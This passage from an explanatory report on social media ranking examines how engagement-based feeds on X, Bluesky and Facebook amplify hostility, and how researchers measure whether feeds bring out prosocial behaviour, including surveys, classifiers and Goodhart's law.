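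Their list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, people in different cultures recognise the same basic values, which are broad goals such as security, achievement or caring for others, and differ mainly in how they rank them. The refined version lists 19 values in four clusters:

- Self-transcendence is concern for other people and for nature.
- Conservation covers security, tradition and keeping to rules.
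- Openness to change covers independence and new experiences.
- Self-enhancement covers personal success and power.

A language model trained on human judgements identified the values in each post. The researchers then used only posts from accounts that a user followed to estimate how each value affected a post's chance of appearing in the "For You" feed. Unlike the audit by Morosini and colleagues, this method isolates the effect of selection.

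X's ranking amplified conservation most (coefficient 0.133) and openness to change slightly (0.034). It demoted self-enhancement (−0.036) and, more strongly, self-transcendence (−0.054). The individual values it demoted included caring and dependability. The posts that lost visibility included those closest to what psychologists call prosocial, so these results bear on whether the feed amplifies the best human traits. They don't show that X amplified hostility, because posts about tradition or rules need not be hostile.

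The researchers used rank correlations to compare feeds with users' values. Suppose one list ranks the 19 values by their importance to a user, and another ranks them by how strongly the feed amplifies them. The correlation is 1 if the lists agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
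| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the feed amplified (replication) | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People in both parties followed accounts that roughly matched their values, but X's ranking selected from those accounts in a way that did not. Across the whole sample, the correlation between users' values and what the ranking amplified was −0.15, which is weak but clearly below zero. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in the main study and slightly positive in the replication, so the difference between the parties is secure, but it would be wrong to say that the feed works against Republicans' values. Users in both parties also believed the feed suited them better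 than it did.

The last rows of the table suggest that replies were a cause. People liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but they replied to a different mix, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly toward posts that conflicted with their values. If X still weighted replies as heavily in 2024 as Twitter had in 2023, those replies would have brought Democrats more of these conflicting posts.

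This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 149 people's likes, reposts and replies, 961 in total, of which only about 65 were replies. Epstein and colleagues also found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform were closer to the values of Republican users. A ranking that rewards general popularity would then suit Republicans better, even if nobody at X wrote a rule to favour them. The researchers call for an experiment to test the mechanism.

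X responded to the study by saying it has since cut such content. The 2024 data can't confirm or refute this. X's newer rule against posts that solicit engagement, if it is active, would be consistent with that claim. Repeating the study on today's feed would be a fair test.

### How far the findings reach

The figures from Twitter and Bluesky point in the same direction as the audit by Morosini and colleagues. The audit's 39% for toxic posts on X is close to the 36% for hostile tweets in February 2023 and the 37% for outrage on Bluesky before the election, probably by coincidence, because the researchers counted different things against different baselines. It is reasonable to conclude that ranking by engagement showed people noticeably more hostility than ranking by time. However, in both Twitter feeds, nearly nine tweets in ten, or more, contained no hostility toward a political opponent.

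Milli and colleagues have the best evidence on what counts as hostile, because the people whose feeds they studied judged the tweets themselves, but their data are the oldest. Brady and colleagues have the cleanest experiment, but they tested an engagement algorithm they had written, without quality corrections like those Facebook had built into its ranking by 2020. Bluesky also changed during the study. Activity grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and the newcomers expressed a little more outrage than earlier users, though no more toxicity.

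All the participants were American, and two of the three studies took place around a presidential election, when people write more about politics and are angrier about it. In a quieter month, or in a country with more than two large parties, the same algorithm would have ranked different posts.

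## Does the hostility come from the ranking or from the people?

Engagement-based ranking learns from what users do, so its results partly reflect the users. Social media companies have long used this as a defence. In 2020 Facebook's vice president of global affairs compared the site to a mirror held up to society, showing everything "good, bad and ugly" in it. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel quotes this defence in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) and rejects it, because he thinks platforms amplify a small group of extreme voices.

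The defence has some support. In *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation*, Delphine Gardiner describes a review of more than 150 articles which found that typical users see very little misinformation. Most exposure occurs in extreme communities that look for it. Misinformation and hostility are different, but if hostile posts follow the same pattern, much of the hostility that platforms deliver goes to people who look for it.

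### Stated and revealed preferences

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want. The companies' defence relies on revealed preferences, arguing that nobody forced the user to click, so she must have wanted what she clicked on. This reasoning works fairly well when someone compares two bicycles before buying one. But people scroll through a feed quickly, often out of habit, and may click on things they would not choose if they stopped to think.

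Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments under them and perhaps replying. Showing her more toxic posts would raise her engagement but make her worse off. Three of the same researchers modeled this problem in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024). In their model, a platform funded by advertising can profit from posts that harm users if those posts keep them on the site. A subscription platform has no such incentive, because harmful posts reduce what people will pay.

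People may also use a product mainly because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with college students and found that the students gained from TikTok and Instagram by the usual economic measure. But the apps also harm students who don't use them, because those students miss out. When the researchers counted this harm, the gain became a loss.

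Sharing is an equally unreliable guide. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 1.2 million posts on X that linked to petitions. Outrage helped the posts spread but did not always bring signatures. In *Psychology of virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel describe a "paradox of virality" in which people often don't like the content they and others share most.

But stated preferences can mislead too. A user may tell a researcher that she wants thoughtful debate because it sounds better than gossip. Milli and colleagues found that a feed built from what Twitter users said they wanted still contained about as many attacks on the other side.

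### Moral and emotional language

Political messages tend to spread further when they express emotion about right and wrong, which psychologists call "moral contagion". Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, gives "fight" and "war" as examples of such words. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 12% more sharing (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The effect compounds, so a message with three such words would get about 40% more shares than one with none.

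In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) had sharply challenged earlier evidence. They invented an absurd "XYZ contagion" and tested whether the letters X, Y and Z helped messages spread. Messages with more of these letters spread further in four of six datasets, according to an extract on MindBlog (2022). A correlation in a large collection of tweets can therefore mean very little.

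The 2025 paper answers part of this objection with a preregistered replication of the 2017 study. It found an effect of 15% in 849,266 new observations, compared with 20% in the original, so the original result was probably not a fluke. The data still can't prove that the words caused the sharing, since people use strong moral language about events that would spread anyway. Experiments are better for testing cause, and those by Brady and Van Bavel (2025) indicate that moral-emotional language does make people more willing to share a message, especially people with strong party loyalties or extreme views. Sharing such messages made them look more committed to their own side but less open-minded, and people on the other side saw them as less worth talking to.

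Moral language need not be hostile, of course. An appeal to help earthquake victims may contain plenty of it.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested hostility more directly by recruiting 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For half of them, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. It hid anything that a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic, which came to 7% of posts, comments and replies. The average toxicity score of what these users saw fell by 73%.

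They then used the platforms slightly less. A combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and users saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social networks such as Reddit. A company that removes toxic posts may therefore lose some business to competitors that don't. Facebook's earlier experience with the angry reaction was more encouraging, but Facebook had only stopped rewarding anger, without hiding the posts.

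The experiment also reduced the average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not alter anything they wrote. This counts against the mirror defence, because it means some of the hostility people bring to a platform is a response to what the platform has shown them.

To find out why toxicity holds attention, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 other people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts later. There were signs that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests they disliked it. Swearing alone made no difference to the price, and participants found a post full of it more entertaining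 than a clean version. So engagement and preference seem to differ for hatred but not for swearing, although many classifiers count both as toxic.

A later experiment found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. After a browser extension had hidden toxic posts for six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than in the comparison groups, and loneliness was 0.34 worse. Hiding the same share of harmless posts had no such effect. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained many posts from peers rather than celebrities and organisations. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable side came from the user's own side. The researchers think the extension cut people off from what their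 friends and allies were arguing about. If so, users benefited from these posts, though perhaps from the company rather than the hostility.

### A model of how sharing makes feeds more extreme

People respond to hostile posts, but that alone doesn't explain how a minority's taste ends up in everyone's feed. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, propose a mechanism. In their model, people visit a platform one after another, and each chooses from a ranked list of news items about some disputed question. Three assumptions describe how people behave:

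1. They tend to click on items that seem to agree with them.
2. They like or share an item only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so more often.
3. They are more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

The platform then ranks the items by popularity:

$$\text{popularity} = \text{clicks} + \eta \times \text{likes and shares}$$

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for how many clicks a like or share is worth. If η is zero, only clicks count.

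Suppose 100 people with moderate views click on a moderate article and 80 people with strong views click on an extreme one. Of the moderate readers, 35% like or share their article, compared with 50% of the others. That makes 35 likes and shares for the moderate article and 40 for the extreme one. If only clicks count, the moderate article leads by 100 to 80. If η is 5, the extreme article leads:

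$$\text{moderate: } 100 + 5 \times 35 = 275$$

$$\text{extreme: } 80 + 5 \times 40 = 280$$

Once η exceeds 4, the extreme article moves to the top, where more people click on it. If an item gets 9% more clicks for each place it rises, the next 180 visitors will click on the extreme article about 88 times instead of 80. Even if none of the eight extra readers likes or shares it, the extreme article gains 288 points from this group, while the moderate one gains about 253. Its lead grows from 5 points to 40 without any change in people's opinions.

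The model depends heavily on the assumption that people with extreme views share more. Germano and colleagues describe this with a curve. In its simplest form, the probability that someone likes or shares an item close to her own view is

$$p = 1 - e^{-z^2/2}$$

where *z* is the distance of her view from the middle, in standard deviations. That gives 12% for someone half a standard deviation from the middle and 86% for someone two standard deviations away. Actual behaviour seems to differ less. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, asked 432 Americans to choose from lists of ten news items and say whether they would like or share what they read. People with extreme views said yes about half the time, and everyone else 30% to 40% of the time. The 9% in the example also comes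 from this experiment. It looks small, but over ten places it adds up: the top item gets about twice as many clicks as the bottom one, other things being equal.

D'Ignazi and colleagues then let the lists change in response to 1,534 new participants. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. The others counted a like or share as 100 extra clicks and were separate for left, centre and right. Centrist news averaged position 2.4 out of 10 in the shared lists. In the separate lists for right-leaning people, it fell to 5.5, behind strongly right-wing news at 3.2. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme news from their own side. People in the centre did not change their choices significantly.

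This confirms that a feedback loop can work on real people, but the participants faced personalized lists and a reward for sharing at the same time. When the researchers simulated the two changes separately, the personalized lists mattered more. Personalization mostly gives people what others like them have chosen, which is closer to how the companies describe what they do. The experiment also measured political extremity rather than hostility, and an article from a strongly partisan outlet may be polite.

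Germano and colleagues looked for the same effect on Facebook after it began to reward comments, reactions and reposts more heavily in 2018. Their 2025 working paper compares surveys from Italy and the United States before and after the change. People who got political information from the internet, and particularly from Facebook, became more likely to hold extreme positions and showed more affective polarization than people who did not. This fits the model, but Facebook users may have changed after 2018 for other reasons.

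In the model, a higher η produces more engagement as well as more extreme content, so a company might not correct the problem voluntarily. Germano and colleagues suggest a tax on likes and shares, which would give platforms a reason to lower η.

### Mistaking loud users for typical ones

A feed filled mostly by its loudest users may also mislead everyone else about what people think. Van Bavel and his colleagues Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario compare social media to a funhouse mirror. About 10% of users write roughly 97% of political tweets, according to an essay by Van Bavel quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, so anyone who treats those tweets as a sample of public opinion will get a distorted idea of it. The funhouse paper's abstract, which appears in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Social media makes you weird* (2024), links this distortion to pluralistic ignorance,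 in which most people misjudge what most other people believe or approve of.

Ranking can make the mistake worse. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested this in four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. The engagement-based rankings filled the feed with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post this kind of content, and those who overestimated more also intended to post more of it. With a ranking designed to bridge political divides, participants saw fewer of these posts but underestimated how common some of them were.

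These results seem to conflict with the Bluesky experiment by Brady and colleagues, in which people with the engagement-based feed gave lower estimates of toxicity than people with the chronological one. The two studies measured different things, since a passionate post for one's own side need not be toxic. Still, the laboratory finding may not hold on a real network, where people can also judge by what they already know about other users.

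### What writers learn

Writers also adapt to the ranking. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), David Clementson argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available to read. A politician whose insults reach ten times as many people as her policy proposals has a reason to write more insults, and rivals who can see those numbers have the same reason.

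Clementson's article is a commentary with no new experiment, but other research supports parts of its argument. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) write that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. In *YouTube Apparatus*, Munger attributes radicalization on YouTube to faster feedback between audiences and creators, who can't avoid seeing their views, likes and comments. In his account, the audience shares responsibility with the software because creators respond to real people's demand.

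If Clementson is right, browser-extension experiments miss much of the effect, because they change too few feeds to give writers a reason to adapt.

### A simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, make the strongest case that ranking is not the main cause of the hostility. They built a small social network in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 500 users. Each user had a profile based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies. Over 10,000 steps, the users posted about news headlines, shared one another's posts and chose whom to follow.

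The network soon developed familiar problems. About 92% of follows stayed within the same political group. The top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so partisanship accounted for roughly 1% of the differences between users.

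Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic network did have a simple one. Half of each ten-post feed came from strangers, and the software favoured strangers' posts with many reposts. Some of the changes they tested removed this preference. When the software instead favoured posts with few reposts, attention was somewhat more evenly spread, but party segregation and the extra reach of partisan users did not measurably change. When it showed strangers' newest posts first, attention was much more evenly spread, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But users were just as segregated by party, and the link between partisanship and reach became stronger. This is decent evidence against chronological feeds as a cure, but little evidence about hostility, which the researchers did not measure.

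They blame the way people repost. A repost puts a message in front of the reposter's followers, some of whom then follow its author, so partisan reposting gradually builds a partisan network. This explanation involves both the people who decide what to repost and the company that designed the repost button.

Simulated users are also a doubtful substitute for real ones. A language model that plays a Republican accountant may be repeating a stereotype, and Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the risk of built-in bias. They found similar patterns with two other models, but models trained on similar text could share the same stereotypes. The simulation also couldn't show whether real people would enjoy the network or leave it. Simulations do sometimes predict real behaviour. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a team that includes researchers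 at Meta tested ways to promote verified news on 13,835 simulated users. When they added news to the feeds, engagement with it changed in the same direction as in a comparable study of humans. But clicking on news is simpler than contempt for political opponents, and nobody has yet shown that simulated users reproduce that contempt accurately.

### How much each side explains

In the Twitter figures from February 2023, hostile tweets made up 8.5% of the chronological feed and 11.6% of the ranked one. About three-quarters of the hostility in the ranked feed would therefore have remained if Twitter had shown people the newest tweets from accounts they followed. By this rough estimate, more of the hostility came from what people wrote and whom they followed than from the ranking.

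That estimate probably understates the ranking's share of the hostility. If writers have spent years learning what spreads, some of the hostility in the chronological feed comes from earlier rankings. But the additional hostility in the ranked feed also depends on people, because a system that learns from replies and shares would be unlikely to promote insults that everyone ignored.

Research on Facebook doesn't settle the question either. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite evidence that users' own choices do more than ranking to limit how much they see of the other side. Germano and colleagues cite a 2025 study that attributes 82% of the polarization in news consumption on Facebook to the feed. These studies measured different things, and neither measured hostility.

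People supply most of the hostility in a feed, and engagement-based ranking gives it a larger audience. Nobody yet knows how much hostility the ranking has added over the years by changing what people write. To find out, a platform would have to change the ranking across a whole country for years and compare that country with a similar one where the ranking stayed the same.

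## How can one measure whether a technology brings out the best in people?

Before researchers compare two ways of ranking a feed, they have to decide what to measure. The options fall into four groups: the content the feed shows, users' judgements of individual posts, the experiences users report, and relations between people.

Companies sort their metrics differently. Cunningham and colleagues list six types: retention (whether people keep coming back), engagement, quality scores for posts, surveys about single posts, surveys about the whole experience, and controls such as "see less like this". Retention and engagement measure only how much people use a product. The list has no separate type for how people treat one another, although some surveys cover it.

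### The content a feed shows

To measure content, researchers collect the posts in people's feeds, have a classifier or human readers label them, and count the labels. Suppose a baseline feed of 100 posts contains 20 prosocial posts and 10 hostile ones, and a new ranking raises these numbers to 32 and 16. The ratio of prosocial to hostile posts is 2 in both feeds, so a platform that tracks the ratio will report no change. A platform that subtracts hostile posts from prosocial ones will report an improvement, from 10 to 16. The separate figures for amplification are:

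$$\text{prosocial: } \frac{32}{20} - 1 = 60\% \qquad \text{hostile: } \frac{16}{10} - 1 = 60\%$$

Readers of the new feed see 60% more hostility, but this is visible only when friendliness and hostility are measured separately. Testing whether a feed strengthens friendliness without strengthening hostility therefore requires a number for each.

A scale with opposites at either end cannot distinguish a mixture of the two from the absence of both. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire for people who have just used a platform, has a five-point scale from "harmful" to "useful" and another from "toxic" to "helpful". Someone who read a cruel insult and a very useful recipe would probably mark the middle of each, as would someone who read nothing of either kind. *AI Application Gives Users Real-Time Feedback on the Level of Peace* (2026) describes a browser extension that rates YouTube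 videos on several such scales, including one from compassion to contempt. Many political speeches express both, with compassion for the speaker's own people and contempt for their neighbours.

Percentages can also hide a change in volume. If a new ranking cuts hostile posts from 10% of the feed to 8%, but people now read 150 posts a day instead of 100, each person sees 12 hostile posts a day instead of 10. It is safer to also report the number of hostile posts each person sees per day.

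Errors in the labels can also make the difference between two feeds look smaller than it is, even when the classifier treats both feeds alike. A classifier that recognises 80% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would count 12.5 hostile posts in the baseline feed above and 17 in the new one, an increase of 36% instead of 60%. Real classifiers may do worse. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) sensibly scores toxicity and hostility separately, but its hostility score matches expert ratings only 74% of the time.

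A label may also cover more than its name suggests. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026) examines posts from seven influence operations on social media. Of the 5,457 posts it counts as hostile, only half attacked people for their identity. Another 30% were partisan, and the rest concerned international politics. Reporting the whole set as "hate speech" would have doubled the true figure. Translation can also distort comparisons between countries by making insults seem milder. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) scores posts in the original Portuguese, citing evidence that machine translation into English lowers toxicity scores, especially for the worst comments.

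Even a perfect count of what appears in a feed would not measure how its readers behave. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after somebody had reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12%. In the second, it scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or what they wrote.

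This result differs from that of the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which people who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. Nextdoor's members use their real names and addresses, so they may already be polite enough to leave little room for improvement. The Nextdoor trials could also have missed a moderate change. In the first, participants wrote about one offensive comment a month per hundred people. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, but because such comments are so rare, an effect of that size would be a change of roughly half the average. Still, cutting exposure by 95% had no visible effect on conduct, which is a good reason to measure conduct directly.

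### What users think of a post

A platform can ask people about posts instead of labelling them. In an item survey, the platform asks a small random sample of the people who have just seen a post a question about it. Facebook has asked whether a post was "worth your time" and whether it was "good for the world". The answers can differ, since a person can find gossip worth their time without thinking it does the world any good.

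Most posts never get a survey response, so companies train models to predict what people would have answered. They can then add the prediction to the ranking formula, just as X adds a predicted like. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe used such surveys. One said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, explaining about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are weak for any single post but may still be useful over millions of them.

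The wording of survey questions matters a great deal. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also tend to give fours and fives on any five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering one negative answer, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

In Facebook's "good for the world" survey, Lindsay recounts, users were more likely to consider posts "bad for the world" if they reached many people, and a team trained a model to find such posts and demote them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former employees have said that Facebook chose this question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was hardly an independent check, though it gave the company a more acceptable reason to demote those posts.

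In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values* (2022), Edwin Chen wanted to go further and judge the whole feed by one question. He drew on his work at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, where he had looked for better goals than watch time and replies. By then he had founded Surge AI, which sells human ratings, so he also stood to gain from the idea.

Chen started from Facebook's stated mission of connecting friends and family. Raters would score each post from 1 to 5 on how much closer it made them feel to those people. A post that made them want to phone the friend who wrote it would get a 5, and one that made them want to unfriend that person would get a 1. To choose between two algorithms, Facebook would show 1,000 raters the top five posts from each and launch the algorithm with the better score. It could also train the ranking to predict the ratings.

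Surge AI had 100 raters judge their own feeds. Their ratings of Facebook, converted to a scale from −2 to +2, averaged 0.47, about halfway between "neutral" and "pretty good". One rater, who uses a wheelchair after a stroke, gave the lowest rating to a dark joke by a longtime friend. The rater wrote that the joke had brought them closer to deleting him, which a count of likes would not have shown.

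Chen's average can also be the same for two very different feeds. If half the posts in a feed score +1 and the other half score 0, the average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if, out of 100 posts, 40 score +2, 45 score 0 and 15 score −2, but those last 15 posts make people want to drop a friend. The best and worst ratings need separate totals for the same reason that prosocial and hostile posts do.

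Chen preferred trained raters to ordinary users because only certain kinds of people answer surveys. He had also often seen users report higher satisfaction after his team deliberately made an algorithm worse, which is a serious reason to be wary of any survey inside an app. But a hired rater can't know whether a photograph of a user's niece makes the user feel closer to her sister, so users have to do the rating for this question.

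Facebook now uses item surveys to help rank one of the largest feeds in the world. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asks a random sample of people how well a short video matches their interests. When Facebook's older rules identified a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, and a model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. So asking people what they think can benefit a company commercially. However, a video that mocks the other party may match a partisan's interests well, just as many Twitter users in the study by Milli and colleagues wanted to see attacks on their opponents.

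### Signals that keep people coming back

A company is more likely to adopt one of these measures if it helps retention, but short tests can be misleading about whether it does. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases. Facebook removed some of its quality corrections, such as those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but within three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, which would have been too early to see either reversal.

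The workshop's participants generally believed that many quality scores improve long-term retention, but they were more cautious about item surveys. Several platforms had found at least one survey whose predicted answers correlated with retention. Other surveys had failed, and nobody knew of clear public evidence.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a large video platform in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. Without survey answers, its model was right 78% of the time about whether a user would return the next day. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time, or matched her interests, did not significantly improve the predictions. Adding answers about how likely she was to return for more posts like it raised accuracy to 83%.

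This supports the workshop's view that the choice of question determines the result, though only for the following day. An answer to the winning question is also nearly the user's own forecast of the outcome being predicted. Like a click, an answer of "very likely" doesn't show that the user is better off.

Another useful signal is whether people press a button to get rid of a post, although they rarely do. On Facebook, people use negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company used this feedback to predict dislikes and added the predictions to its ranking, answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Companies have to limit the influence of these buttons because some users report or block posts to hide them from everyone else.

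### What users say about their experience

Surveys about single posts miss whatever builds up over weeks. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, follows a nationally representative panel of American adults, with a sample of 1,965. It asks the users of each service four questions about the past 28 days:

- Did they witness or experience something that affected them negatively?
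- Did they see content they consider bad for the world, for example because it was misleading, hateful or unnecessarily divisive?
- Did they experience a meaningful connection with others?
- Did they learn something useful, or something that helped them understand an important matter?

Each question's result is the percentage of a service's users who say yes. Two questions are about good experiences and two are about bad ones, and the index reports the two kinds separately.

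Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports the latest results, which run to January 2025. X had the highest share of users who had seen content they thought was bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%. Neither figure had changed significantly since early 2023. On YouTube, 50.9% of users had learned something useful or important, and Reddit was statistically tied with YouTube after steady gains. More than half the users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging reported a meaningful connection. X, Reddit, YouTube, Nextdoor and Pinterest tied for the lowest rate of meaningful connection.

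Pinterest users, who mostly collect pictures, reported the fewest bad personal experiences in the survey. Pinterest would therefore rank as the best of the surveyed services on an index that measured only harm, even though few of its users feel closer to anyone there.

The index counts a person who saw one hateful post the same as a person who saw fifty. It can also change because different people are answering. Suppose 40 of a network's 100 users have seen something bad for the world. If 25 people leave, including 20 of those 40, the rate among the rest falls from 40% to 27% without any change to the feed. X lost more than a quarter of its American users during the survey, so its rate could have stayed at 33% even if its feed got worse.

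Users' politics affect their answers too. *What on social media is bad for the world* reports that about one in four X users had seen political content they considered bad for the world, but two of those users may well be objecting to opposite kinds of content. Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics* finds that Republicans view X far more positively than Democrats do.

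A broad question can give a more positive impression. When the Pew Research Center (2025) asked X users about their overall experience, 37% called it mostly positive, 23% mostly negative and 40% neither. These figures are compatible with the Neely results, because someone can enjoy X on most days and still see a good deal there that she thinks is bad for the world.

Researchers can also use the Neely questions to compare rankings. Stray and colleagues did so in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but merged all four questions into one index. The index worsened by 0.038 standard deviations under the new rankings, even though political polarization fell slightly. They describe this as an increase in negative experiences in the abstract but as a reduction in positive ones in the main text, and the merged index can't show which is right.

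Changes to a product tend to affect people's answers to narrow questions more than their answers to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Instagram study in which hiding the number of likes reduced unfavourable comparisons with other people by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. In another experiment, recent changes to Instagram had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common, so asking only whether people had been bullied would have missed the improvement.

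### Relations between people

A goal that concerns how people feel about and treat one another needs measures of exactly that. The main ones are these:

| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer | Warmth toward each group, from 0 to 100 | People may think of a party's leaders instead of its voters |
| Social distance | Comfort with having a friend from the other group | An imaginary friend is easy to accept |
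| Trust | How far people think others can be trusted | It may not cover the group they dislike |
| Accuracy about others' views | The difference between a guess and the other group's real answers | It can improve because the other group gets worse |
| Cooperation and replies | Money shared with a stranger, or kind and hostile replies | People behave better when watched, and hostile acts may be rare |

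These measures don't always change together. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, general trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but empathy between political groups did not change measurably. Researchers who measured only trust would have reached a different conclusion about the same feeds from researchers who measured only empathy.

People's beliefs about their political opponents can become more accurate for good or bad reasons. Stray and colleagues asked people to guess how far an average supporter of the other party would think political violence justified. Suppose, in an invented example, that Democrats guess 40 on a 100-point scale and Republicans' real average is 10, an error of 30 points. A year later, the error could fall to 20 because Democrats' guess had dropped to 30, which would be good news, or because the guess had stayed at 40 while Republicans' real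 support for violence had doubled. Researchers should therefore publish the guess and the real average as well as the difference.

Feeling thermometers and survey questions about friendship and trust all rely on what people say about themselves. Behaviour is better evidence of cooperation. In a laboratory, researchers can give someone $10 and see how much they share with a stranger from the other political party, although people may be more generous with a researcher's money than with their own. On a platform, researchers can count kind and hostile replies between members of different groups.

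Counting kind and hostile replies separately is safer than tracking the percentage that are kind. If people write 60 kind replies and 40 hostile ones across party lines, and half of the hostile replies then disappear, the kind share rises from 60% to 75%, even though people have written no more kind replies. The feed has reduced hostility, which has some value, but it hasn't brought out anything better in people.

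### Goodhart's law

All these measures become less reliable when someone is rewarded for improving them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target. A measure usually agrees with the real goal in most cases but not all. People under pressure to raise the number, and ranking systems designed to raise it, find the cases where the two differ.

Chen watched this happen at three companies. YouTube rewarded watch time, and videos became needlessly long. Twitter rewarded favourites and replies, and toxic posts rose to the top. At Facebook, according to Surge AI, the experiments that most increased "meaningful social interactions" were regularly also the ones that most increased low-quality content.

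A platform that used a toxicity score as its target could expect something similar. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of hostility in news comments, labels a comment "civil" if it has no profanity, personal attacks or derogatory remarks about social groups. The reply "It must be restful to go through life with so few facts" is plainly contemptuous, but it has no swear word or slur, so a classifier trained on open insults could easily miss it.

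Suppose a feed has ten hostile posts and a filter detects eight of them. If the people who wrote five of those eight learn to phrase their contempt politely, the filter detects only three. Measured hostility has fallen by more than 60%, but readers still see ten hostile posts. Some people already do this. Grüning and Katsaros mention research on veiled speech, which is written to evade detection.

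Measures of good qualities can fail in the same way. Stray and colleagues had planned to promote nuanced comments, but they removed their nuance classifier because it mostly detected length. A platform that rewarded high scores would have taught people to write longer comments. They also removed a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts.

Surveys can also be manipulated, though less easily. In 2020, the Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* warned that systems built solely to improve survey answers would probably fail in predictable ways. Video makers already ask viewers for likes, and they could also ask for top marks in a survey.

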